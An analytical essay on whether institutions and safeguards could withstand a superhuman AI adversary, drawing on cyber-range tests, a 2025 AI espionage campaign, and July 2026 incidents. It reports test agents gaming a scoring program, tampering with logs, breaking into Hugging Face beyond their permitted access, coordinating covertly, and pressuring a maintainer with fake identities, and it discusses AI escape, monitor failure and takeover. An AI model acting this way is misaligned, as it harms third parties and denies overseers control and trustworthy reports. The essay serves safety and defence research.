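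Zero Energy still had no security team, human or AI, to investigate suspicious activity. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", so the test resembles the TrustedSec exercises that skip the break-in. It shows that these models can reach an objective once inside, but it provides little evidence about whether they could get in and none about whether they could stay hidden.

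A security team might have had enough time to stop GPT-6.2 Astra, which typically needed more than 15 hours, compared with one hour for the hypothetical AI attacker in the time-race model. A team that detected the attack within five minutes and took two hours to approve isolating a machine would have stopped it about 13 hours before it finished. But if the team had taken 14 days to notice, the median in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the attack would have finished almost two weeks earlier. A model that already knew the way through a network might be much faster than one that had to do the research first.

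The range also differed from a real company's network in other ways. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onward. The network was small, with no real users, cloud services or old equipment. Some of these differences helped the models, but a real company's forgotten servers and careless users would also help an attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

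Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or as evidence that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

### AI agents on the live internet

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state used the company's Claude models to spy on about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The group broke into a small number of its targets and took some data.

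Anthropic noticed the campaign by monitoring its own service, then banned the accounts and warned the victims. Because it could see the attackers' activity, it could also count the organizations that kept them out, apparently most of the roughly 30 targets. Case reports rarely include such a count. Some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders can't check its account of the campaign.

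Mandiant attributed most successful intrusions to familiar human and organizational failures, and did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. This is reasonable evidence that attackers didn't yet need AI, but weaker evidence about how often they used it. An investigator who finds a login with a stolen password may be unable to tell whether a person or a program entered it.

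In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access but got it anyway. OpenAI later counted 41 Hugging Face servers on which the agents had run code and four private code repositories they had downloaded. It also says they obtained limited internal data.

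About 1,200 agents took part in the wider activity. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages, and some divided up the work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent three investigators, one of them from the nonprofit Redwood Research, to OpenAI for a total of six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs.

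The agents had the skill to break into a company, but doing so didn't improve their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that many agents already had the correct answers but believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the agents broke in because of a mistaken belief.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. The agents were in its production systems from July 11 to July 13. This dwell time of about two days is far shorter than in most of the human espionage cases, but the agents still had time to copy private data.

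OpenAI was slower to understand what was happening on its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to notice the same behavior, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test.

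On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents regained internet access the next day. An alert on July 19 led investigators to connect the activity to Hugging Face. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

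OpenAI had readable traces of the intrusion for weeks, but some of the people who saw them did not know what others had seen. Its first attempt to remove the agents also failed, because they found another way out after responders closed the known one. The company says the incident did not affect its customers' data or services, but it has not shown that a malicious attacker with the same access would also have left them unaffected.

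AISI had a similar incident that month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs.

These figures don't give a reliable rate for either model. Some agents found accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online, so the runs influenced each other. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks, leading agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had correct instructions.

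In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the contribution in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still refused. In another case, a member of the public grew suspicious of some code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

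AISI's security staff detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that several attempts had failed narrowly and only because people were vigilant. AISI had been relying on general security monitoring and is now adding software that can block an agent's actions during a test.

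The four outcomes differ considerably across these incidents:

| Incident | Entry | Concealment | Objective reached | Lasting harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A small number of about 30 targets | Unclear | In some cases | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | About two days | No | None known | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's research systems, May–July 2026 | Yes | Partial, with several missed warnings | No | None known | OpenAI |
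| AISI's live-internet runs, July 2026 | No known entry to the open-source project | Up to three days from AISI | No | None found | A maintainer and AISI |

Only the espionage campaign involved people who intended to attack the victims. The other incidents are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they will do it, because OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards and given the agents very hard tasks.

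Criminals and other attackers have since begun to use autonomous tools more openly. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that the NCSC has recorded several incidents involving such tools since September 2026. Some led to intrusions and disrupted the victims' work. The attackers exploited weak passwords and other old mistakes rather than new software flaws, and the tools can find such mistakes within minutes.

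Four familiar routes, such as phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, were the starting point for 88 percent of incidents at large organizations in the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. A company with an exposed server and a weak password may have escaped notice for years only because no attacker had time to look.

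### Attacks through people

AI can now persuade people better than some human experts can. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The donation result is especially informative because people gave their own money instead of just reporting that they had changed their minds. But asking for a password is different from asking for a donation, because employees have often been trained to refuse requests for passwords and can call a colleague to check. In AISI's incident, the maintainer rejected the code even though what appeared to be several people wanted him to accept it.

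Better persuasion may not help much with a single deceptive message, since RAND's experts already gave a criminal syndicate more than an 80 percent chance of deceiving someone at an average company. It could matter more where deception now takes a lot of time and effort. The person behind the XZ Utils backdoor spent over two years earning one maintainer's trust, whereas an AI system might attempt the same with hundreds of projects at once. Neither the persuasion study nor AISI's incident shows whether an AI system could maintain a false identity for that long.

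### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws before attackers do. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a competition in August 2025 in which automated systems searched open-source software for flaws that the organizers had inserted. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted. An 80 percent repair rate is impressive, but the organizers knew which flaws they had planted and could easily check the repairs. The maintainers of ordinary software have to work out whether a reported flaw is real and whether the proposed fix will break something else.

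AISI used several leading models to look for security problems in its own cloud systems. It reports that every model found problems worth fixing and that the models had different strengths, which is a reason to use more than one. This evidence is useful because it comes from a working organization rather than a competition, but it doesn't show what share of the problems the models found.

Some developers try to give defenders a head start. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to help secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. Skeptics said that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of hacking tests. If they are right, such a head start lasts only until a competitor catches up.

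People are often the bottleneck between finding a flaw and fixing it. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free data-transfer program curl, stopped paying for reports of flaws after a flood of poor ones, many of them written with AI. He wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that fewer than 5 percent of the reports submitted in 2025 described real flaws. At that rate, a volunteer who spends half an hour on each report needs, on average, more than ten hours to find one real flaw.

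More accurate AI would reduce false reports, but it could also produce more real ones than maintainers can handle. If a project can fix 10 flaws a week and an AI system finds 50 a week, the project will have 400 known, unfixed flaws after ten weeks, and an attacker with a similar system can find many of them too. Haigh therefore advises organizations to fix flaws within hours rather than days. However, organizations cannot install a fix until maintainers have written it, and a rushed fix may disrupt the service it was supposed to protect.

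In the OpenAI incident, the agents found a flaw in a widely used commercial product before its maker did. OpenAI reported the flaw to the maker on July 6, a day after responders discovered the takeover. Other customers benefited from the discovery only because the attackers happened to be inside a company that wanted to report it.

Good measurements of AI's effect on detection and response are harder to find. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that organizations that used AI and automation extensively in security identified and contained breaches about 80 days faster on average. IBM sells such products, and organizations that buy them may also have larger and better security teams, so the finding doesn't establish that AI accounts for all 80 days.

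OpenAI claims that the monitoring it uses on its public products would have recognized the July behavior as unsafe. This is plausible because the monitoring can examine an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and some agents wrote that they might be exceeding their instructions. But OpenAI reached this conclusion after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An organization under attack from someone else's AI would see only the AI's actions, since its reasoning stays on the attacker's computers.

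The British government has begun testing leading models in its own cyber defense. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the NCSC, gives as one reason that tests in artificial environments provide only a limited understanding. This limitation applies to tests of both attackers and defenders. AISI measured AI attackers when nobody was responding, and DARPA measured AI defenders when nobody was attacking. Neither result shows which side would win if both used AI on the same network.

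### Measured abilities and missing measurements

The tested systems come closest to a superhuman adversary on tasks that can be broken into many attempts with clear feedback, such as finding a route through a simulated network. But AISI's test of that task used one small company, not a target that a leading intelligence service had failed to penetrate.

| Ability | Evidence | Compared with skilled humans |
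|---|---|---|
| Taking over a network from inside | All completed Zero Energy runs | Probably comparable, without active defenders |
| Working cheaply and in large numbers | $168 per run, and about 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident | Better |
| Persuading strangers | The AISI and Oxford study | Better in the tasks tested |
| Choosing worthwhile objectives | Days of effort in July for no gain in score | Apparently worse |
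| Coordinating many agents | Divided work, but also interfered with each other | Unclear |
| Evading an active security team | No range test; detection in all the known incidents | Unmeasured |
| Running a secret operation for months | None of these tests lasted long enough | Unmeasured |

The agents were detected in every known incident, but this is weak evidence that they are bad at hiding, because nobody can count the incidents that went undetected. They also had little reason to be careful in July. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and some made so many requests that they knocked an internal service offline. An agent whose task depended on staying hidden might behave differently.

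Defenders also can't rely on AI agents' poor judgment to protect them. The agents in July misunderstood what would improve their score, but a human operator could have corrected them with a single message. A spy agency can already supply the objectives and patience, and use an AI system for its speed and low cost. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but it expects human guidance to improve their results.

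These comparisons may not hold for long. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face intrusion in July, never solved Zero Energy, while the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. AISI plans to strengthen the separation between the range's networks and to test models that start outside as well as inside. To measure concealment, it would also need a security team that monitors activity and is free to respond.

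## Whether the evidence carries over to a superhuman adversary

Nobody has seen an institution defend itself against a superhuman adversary, so every claim about one is an inference from human attackers and today's AI systems. The usual inference is an argument from the stronger case: if a good burglar can pick a lock, a better burglar can pick it too. Applied to institutions, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

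1. Skilled human attackers defeat well-defended organizations.
2. A superhuman adversary would be at least as capable as those attackers.
3. A defense that fails against one attacker also fails against any attacker who is at least as capable.
4. The institutions that would have to stop a superhuman adversary are no better defended than the organizations humans have already defeated.
5. So a superhuman adversary would defeat these institutions, and their safeguards would fail.

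### The argument at its best

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) take the argument furthest in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. They expect a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, to win a conflict with humanity as easily as modern chess programs beat the best players. A spectator who can't predict any of the program's moves can still predict that it will win. If the comparison is right, defenders should not feel safe just because they can't think of an attack that would work.

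*AI safety mindset*, an article from the online AI reference work Arbital, explains why failing to think of an attack is poor evidence of safety. While a bridge designer only has to find one design that stays up, a security designer has to find one that defeats every attack the opponent can think of, and a more intelligent opponent can think of more. According to Arbital, people who trust their own scheme have often imagined an adversary who looks at it and gives up.

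In the book's online supplement, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite humanity's "terrible track record of cybersecurity" and refer readers to the breaches of US telecom companies. They also argue that an AI buried in concrete would be harmless, but nobody could use it. If an employee follows the AI's instructions to build a machine she doesn't understand, the AI is acting on the world through her. Institutions such as banks face the same difficulty, because a bank that accepts no outside messages is secure but can't serve customers.

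*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post co-written by Otto Barten, proposes a "single domain theorem": if attackers can win in one domain, such as hacking or persuasion, and that win is enough for a takeover, then strong defenses in every other domain don't help. The post also points out that defenders have to obey the law, so an AI that works for the police can't break into servers or manipulate bystanders whenever that would be useful, the way a hostile AI can.

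### Where the argument moves from entry to lasting harm

"Defeat" means something different in the conclusion than in the first premise. In the telecom breaches, Salt Typhoon got in, stayed hidden and took call records, but customers could still make calls. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone would die. Evidence of entry and theft does little to support a claim about lasting harm on that scale. According to Lawfare's review of their book, one question it leaves open is whether a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with its makers') would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

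The first premise also holds only for some organizations. The public record leaves out most failed attempts, and at least two US military commands have kept red teams out. The argument therefore shows at most that a superhuman adversary would defeat the kinds of organizations that humans already defeat.

Whether the adversary would be "at least as capable" depends on its resources as well as its intelligence. The makers of Stuxnet reportedly had a recruited engineer, a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars, and governments that could protect them from arrest. A newly built AI would start with none of these, though it might acquire them, for instance by stealing money and hiring people. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs of human ability could do so, because they might quickly rival human civilization in numbers and resources. But the record of human attacks can't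 confirm this prediction about how far such AIs would spread.

With these corrections, the argument still gives a useful lower limit on what a superhuman adversary could do. RAND's experts thought a top state operation would probably get into an air-gapped network at an average company. A superhuman adversary with the same resources and objective should do at least as well. The same reasoning applies to stealing emails or getting a fake employee hired, but not to an objective that no human attacker has reached.

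Much then depends on how many institutions must fail before the harm becomes irreversible. Suppose an adversary has an independent 80 percent chance of defeating each of 20 institutions. If it must defeat all 20, it has about a 1 percent chance of success. If defeating any one is enough, it is almost certain to succeed, and even a 5 percent chance against each would give it a 64 percent chance overall.

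The single domain theorem applies only to a domain where one failure is enough. The theorem is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on showing that such a domain exists. The post suggests that making an incredibly deadly biological weapon may qualify. It estimates that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in hacking, and that the balance in persuading individuals is unclear, but it calls all these estimates speculative.

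### Limits that intelligence does not remove

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND reply that even a superintelligence would be bound by the limits of computation, information and physics. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing and don't claim that a perfect defense is possible. They want engineers to start from components that rest on a known limit, specify how the components interact, add rules that keep the system usable, and state exactly what they assume the attacker can do.

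Encryption shows how a limit on computation can constrain an attacker. A modern key can have 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second for ten billion years would test fewer than one in 10⁴¹ of them. Intelligence doesn't help an attacker who has to try keys one at a time, but it might help them find a shortcut. Nobody has proved that the common ciphers have no shortcuts. Arbital gives the example of RSA, a widely used cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Mathematicians have good reasons to think factoring is hard for ordinary computers, but know it is much easier for quantum computers.

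Limits on information are firmer. Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging a message while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. As they give AIvan more abilities, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add protections. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment so that it leaks no radio signals, and adopt ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and never reused.

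Suppose Alice wants to send the digit 7 and the next digit on the pad is 5. She adds them, drops the ten and sends 2. If AIvan intercepts the 2, it learns nothing about Alice's digit, however intelligent it is, because each of the ten possible pad digits was equally likely and each would imply a different message.

The guarantee covers only the message in transit. Alice and Bob must first exchange the pad in secret, and Bob must later read the message and act on it. An adversary that deceives Bob doesn't need to break the cipher. Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore call people "side channels", or routes around a security protocol. They argue that a safeguard should require several people to act together, because persuasion is uncertain and each attempt risks exposure.

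One way to do this is to divide a secret into parts. Suppose five directors each hold part of a key, any three parts open the vault, and an adversary has an independent 30 percent chance of persuading each director. The adversary persuades at least three of them about 16 percent of the time. Requiring all five parts lowers this to 0.2 percent, but then one missing director means the vault can't be opened. Any director who refuses can also raise the alarm. But these figures assume independence, and a forged order from someone all five trust might persuade them together.

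Yudkowsky reports in the book's supplement that he once played a confined AI in a private chat and persuaded another person to let him out, winning $20. This is some evidence that a merely human persuader can sway a single gatekeeper. The stakes were low, and it is little evidence of how five people who can consult each other would respond.

A serious objection to RAND's hypothesis is that humans have already beaten several of the safeguards it relies on. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, Storm-0558 obtained a signing key from a company with excellent cryptographers, and the XZ Utils attacker gained the maintainer's trust. If humans can beat these safeguards, they seem a strange choice for stopping a superhuman attacker.

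The objection can be partly answered. As far as anyone knows, the attackers in these cases bypassed the limits rather than breaking them. Someone apparently carried Stuxnet into the plant, and Storm-0558 probably stole the key instead of calculating it. The mathematics was sound, but the institutions had left other ways in. Such safeguards protect only the parts of an institution that depend on them, which in most institutions is a small part.

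Adding safeguards doesn't always help. Arbital describes how the designers of Germany's Enigma cipher machine added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. This made the machine more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers.

Hardening systems also takes years. Barak notes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that researchers knew in 1996 of weaknesses in MD5, a method of computing digital fingerprints for files. Practical attacks followed in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020. The Pentagon's last zero trust deadlines fall in fiscal 2033. Zvi writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that AI will soon be able to automate attacks on every system, including old ones that nobody has bothered to attack but that critical infrastructure often depends on.

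Vermeer and Heitzenrater can answer that institutions should start now with what matters most. That is reasonable if a superhuman adversary is many years away, but if one arrives within a few years, only the work that institutions have finished by then will protect them.

### Strength in numbers

Barak doesn't expect defenders to stop every attack by a superhuman AI, but he argues that humanity can survive one. He warns that he states his opinions in their strongest form, without caveats. In his view, the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its present technology, including dozens of nuclear weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are stronger.

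Barak treats intelligence as a quantity of computing power that people can use for attack, defense or ordinary business. Today's order survives because police, armies and other defenders have far more resources than criminals and terrorists. Better AI multiplies what both sides can do, so he expects the balance to hold as long as the defenders' AI dominates. He also thinks the difficulty of an attack rises faster than its scale. For example, killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

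This leads Barak to reject the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis that some level of technology would devastate civilization by default. He expects defenders' AI to discover dangerous technologies first, leaving people time to prepare. He cites the pandemic as evidence that governments can act quickly and impose harsh measures. But governments imposed most of those measures after the virus had spread, and the history of MD5 shows that people can know about a danger for decades without removing it.

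North Korea supports Barak's argument more than he makes explicit, because it shows that some of the four outcomes can happen without the others. Hundreds of American companies have hired its workers, and its hackers have disrupted English hospitals, but the country is too weak to dominate anyone. If defenders were stronger than hostile AI, the world might likewise face constant intrusions without a catastrophe.

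Having more resources overall may not protect a particular institution, however. Suppose defenders have 100 times as much computing power as a hostile AI but spread it evenly over 10,000 organizations. If the AI concentrates on one of them, it has 100 times as much computing power as its target. Defenders can reduce this disadvantage by sharing fixes, since one well-tested fix can protect all 10,000 organizations. A court or small regulator without its own experts would depend heavily on these shared fixes.

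Barak's argument also depends on defenders having AI they can trust. If the AI they use to watch for intruders shares an intruder's goals, their larger resources work against them. Kokotajlo, a forecaster whom Rodriguez interviewed, warns that one to five companies might each run a million copies of a few leading AIs, so that about ten "minds" would decide almost everything. A million copies of one model would give defenders a large workforce but hardly any independent opinions. Arbital adds that superintelligences set against each other might find ways to cooperate instead.

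Barak accepts that a single superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about whether defenders will have comparable AI of their own and whether they can make it reliable. The history of attacks by humans can't settle either question, because those defenders never had to consider whether their own security software had goals opposed to theirs.

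He also argues that detection matters more than prevention, and quotes his former colleague Butler Lampson, who said that burglars stay away because of the alarm rather than the lock. A company can run more investigations into suspicious activity without making its service worse, so the main limit is how many it can afford. This supports the assume-breach approach, but detection only helps if someone responds to the warnings, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

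### The five conditions against a superhuman adversary

A superhuman adversary would leave fewer traces that defenders can read, but it would still leave some. It could presumably imitate normal work even better than BRICKSTORM's operators did. It would still need electricity, materials and people's help to do anything large in the physical world, and it couldn't alter a paper ledger in a locked room through a network. Readable traces are therefore least reliable for small digital actions and more reliable for large physical ones.

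Defenders also have to recognize what the traces mean, because a complete log is much less useful to people who don't know what to look for. Arbital describes how the makers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat every crash as a possible security flaw. The Pentagon operators, by contrast, ignored a test attack because their system often crashed. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) reports that experts have no clear consensus on which warning signs matter most when an AI escapes human oversight.

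The time condition fails if the adversary can finish before a person approves the response. Current AI systems have taken over a hardened test network in hours, although nobody was defending it. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. To preserve the condition, defenders would need delays that the adversary can't shorten by thinking faster, such as a connection so slow that copying a large file takes six months.

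Institutions could use a period of nearly human-level AI to practice against weaker systems. One commenter on *The problem*, a post about the danger of superintelligence, guessed that three years of working with nearly human-level AI would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

A trusted core can stay secure only if it is small, separate from other networks and simple enough to check. Most organizations' cores are none of these, and intruders have reached parts of the core at Microsoft, several telecom companies and OpenAI. Rodriguez reports Kokotajlo's claim that security experts at major AI companies believe the Chinese state has probably already penetrated those companies. The claim is second-hand and hard to verify, but if it is accurate, security experts at some of the companies most likely to build a superhuman AI don't trust their own networks.

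Using AI for defense makes this condition harder to meet. An organization that lets AI decide which alerts to ignore has added the AI to its trusted core, and an AI is much harder to check than a lock or a short program.

Vermeer, in a separate RAND paper, considered how governments might fight a rogue AI that had copied itself around the world, and concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable. Drastic measures against the internet would slow the AI's spread and disrupt its coordination, but they would also severely disrupt society, and the internet is too redundant for them to work completely. Using a specialized AI to hunt the rogue one is speculative, and the hunter might itself get out of control. An AI that is still inside one building would be much easier to remove, although US telecom companies have struggled to prove that they removed even human intruders.

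The evidence is mixed on whether an AI intruder would have little to lose from a failed attempt. Each attempt can take very few resources, and losing one copy may not matter to the adversary. But an adversary with long-term plans could lose a great deal if one clumsy attempt leads governments to shut down every copy, so it might be more cautious than a human spy. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on a case in which caution would not help. A model that expects its developer to replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. Whether the adversary has little to lose therefore depends on what it wants and how long it expects to last, which nobody can measure in advance.

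### Harm that nobody can repair

Organizations that assume breach tolerate some intrusions because they can recover from most of them. A company that loses $5 million a year to breaches can budget for the loss. But averages are a poor guide when one failure would end the institution or kill the people it protects, because years without a failure don't make up for it. If the chance of such a failure is 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding it for 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent.

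Irreversible harm also prevents learning. Barak notes that commercial aviation took 50 years to reduce its death rate about a hundredfold, and argues that AI safety won't have as long. According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a space agency that fails to land a spacecraft can try again after a few years and a few hundred million dollars, but if the book is right, nobody could try again after losing control of a superintelligence. A comment under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts failures people can learn from with one that "kills the observer".

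If Barak is right that larger attacks become disproportionately harder, hostile AIs would cause many moderate disasters for each extreme one, so a long series of smaller incidents might come first. The incidents of July 2026 were warnings of this kind, and OpenAI and AISI both learned from them. But lessons from a weak adversary may not apply to a much stronger one, since a network that repels many clumsy agents could still fail against the first one that is good at hiding.

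Institutions therefore need a stricter rule for actions that nobody can undo. For most systems, detecting an intruder and restoring the data is enough. A laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens has to make sure that an intruder who controls every computer still can't open the freezer. The Defense Science Board's advice to protect the nuclear deterrent first follows the same reasoning.

### From networks to regulators, auditors, courts and boards

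Nearly all the evidence about assume breach comes from computer networks. Nobody has publicly run a red-team exercise on a supreme court, for example, so conclusions about other institutions rest on analogy. In such an institution, the equivalent of a network intruder could be a person who secretly works for the adversary, a forged document that officials accept as real, or an AI adviser whose recommendations serve someone else.

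| Condition | Computer network | Regulator, auditor, court or board |
|---|---|---|
| Readable traces | Automatic logs of most actions | Filings, minutes and testimony, but little record of private influence |
| Time to respond | Minutes to weeks | Usually weeks to years, although emergency orders can take hours |
| Trusted core | Identity service, logs and backups | Honest members, authentic evidence and rules for appointments |
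| Removal and repair | Eviction and clean backups | Dismissal, appeal and new laws, but no copy of lost trust or expertise |
| Cost to the intruder | Lost tools and access | Fines, frozen assets and prison for human helpers |

These institutions are worse off on the first two conditions. An analyst can search a million logins for an odd one, but nobody records every conversation in which someone might have influenced a judge. An auditor who reviews a company once a year can't stop an adversary that needs only a week, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress would confront people with problems much faster than institutions are designed to handle.

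Repair is difficult in a different way. If a regulator approves hundreds of products over three years on the advice of a compromised expert, it can't return to the state it was in before he arrived. It has to review each decision while companies and customers rely on the products. An appeal court can reverse a bad judgment, but usually only after months, and only if one of the parties suspects something went wrong.

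However, such institutions have an advantage over most networks because they require agreement among people who can think for themselves. Suppose a board has nine members, and an adversary has an independent 20 percent chance of misleading each one. The chance that it misleads a majority is only about 2 percent. If all nine rely on the same briefing, or each privately consults the same AI model, the chance rises back to 20 percent. Boards therefore need separate sources of information to benefit from their numbers.

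Legal force gives defenders another advantage. A court can order a company to hand over records, freeze an account or cut the power to a data center. It can also punish people who help the adversary, which makes helpers harder to recruit. But officials usually need a legal reason to act. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that they might have no authority to stop an AI that gained power without breaking any law.

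Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when an AI incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers. Both measures would create records outside the affected company, where an intruder in its network couldn't delete them. It is unclear how well such laws would work, which is why *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 US experts.

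### What people conclude in practice

Vermeer and Heitzenrater's reply favors hardening a small core. This makes sense for secrets, pathogens and weapons, where a few physical barriers can protect a great deal. It helps less where the valuable part of an institution is its judgment. A central bank, for example, can't isolate the economists who set interest rates from all the information they need.

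Limiting what any one agent can reach applies more widely, because an institution can do it without knowing who the adversary is. For instance, a ministry might give an AI assistant access only to the files a task needs. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to do the opposite. They say AI developers are already connecting their products to email, photos and calendars because this makes money, and that cautious companies lose customers to reckless ones. Limits on access that depend on each company's restraint may therefore not last without regulation.

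Somani and colleagues emphasize emergency preparation, including regular exercises and fast containment measures. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly wants resilience and risk management to be core parts of national AI strategy. Such preparation is worthwhile even if no superhuman adversary ever exists, because hospitals and power companies also need to survive ordinary attacks and failures. But it helps only after something has gone wrong. A reply under *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls the post's whole set of defenses a stopgap that would add months to years of safety but be inadequate against AI that strategizes at a truly superhuman level.

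Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build a superhuman AI. If the first truly superhuman AI might do irreversible harm, and no one can test the defenses beforehand, preventing anyone from building it avoids having to rely on them. People who think defenders will have equally capable AI, as Barak does, have much less reason to accept the drawbacks of a ban, which could include losing medical and scientific advances that the same AI might have produced.

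A ban would also depend on institutions, but their opponents would be human. Inspectors would have to find companies or states secretly training a forbidden AI, and the record of human attackers applies directly to that task. Intelligence agencies kept Stuxnet hidden for years, so a determined state might also conceal a training program, although a large data center is harder to hide than software. Even if a ban delayed a superhuman adversary by only five years, a regulator could use that time to separate its critical systems, train its staff and find out which of its safeguards fail against weaker attackers.
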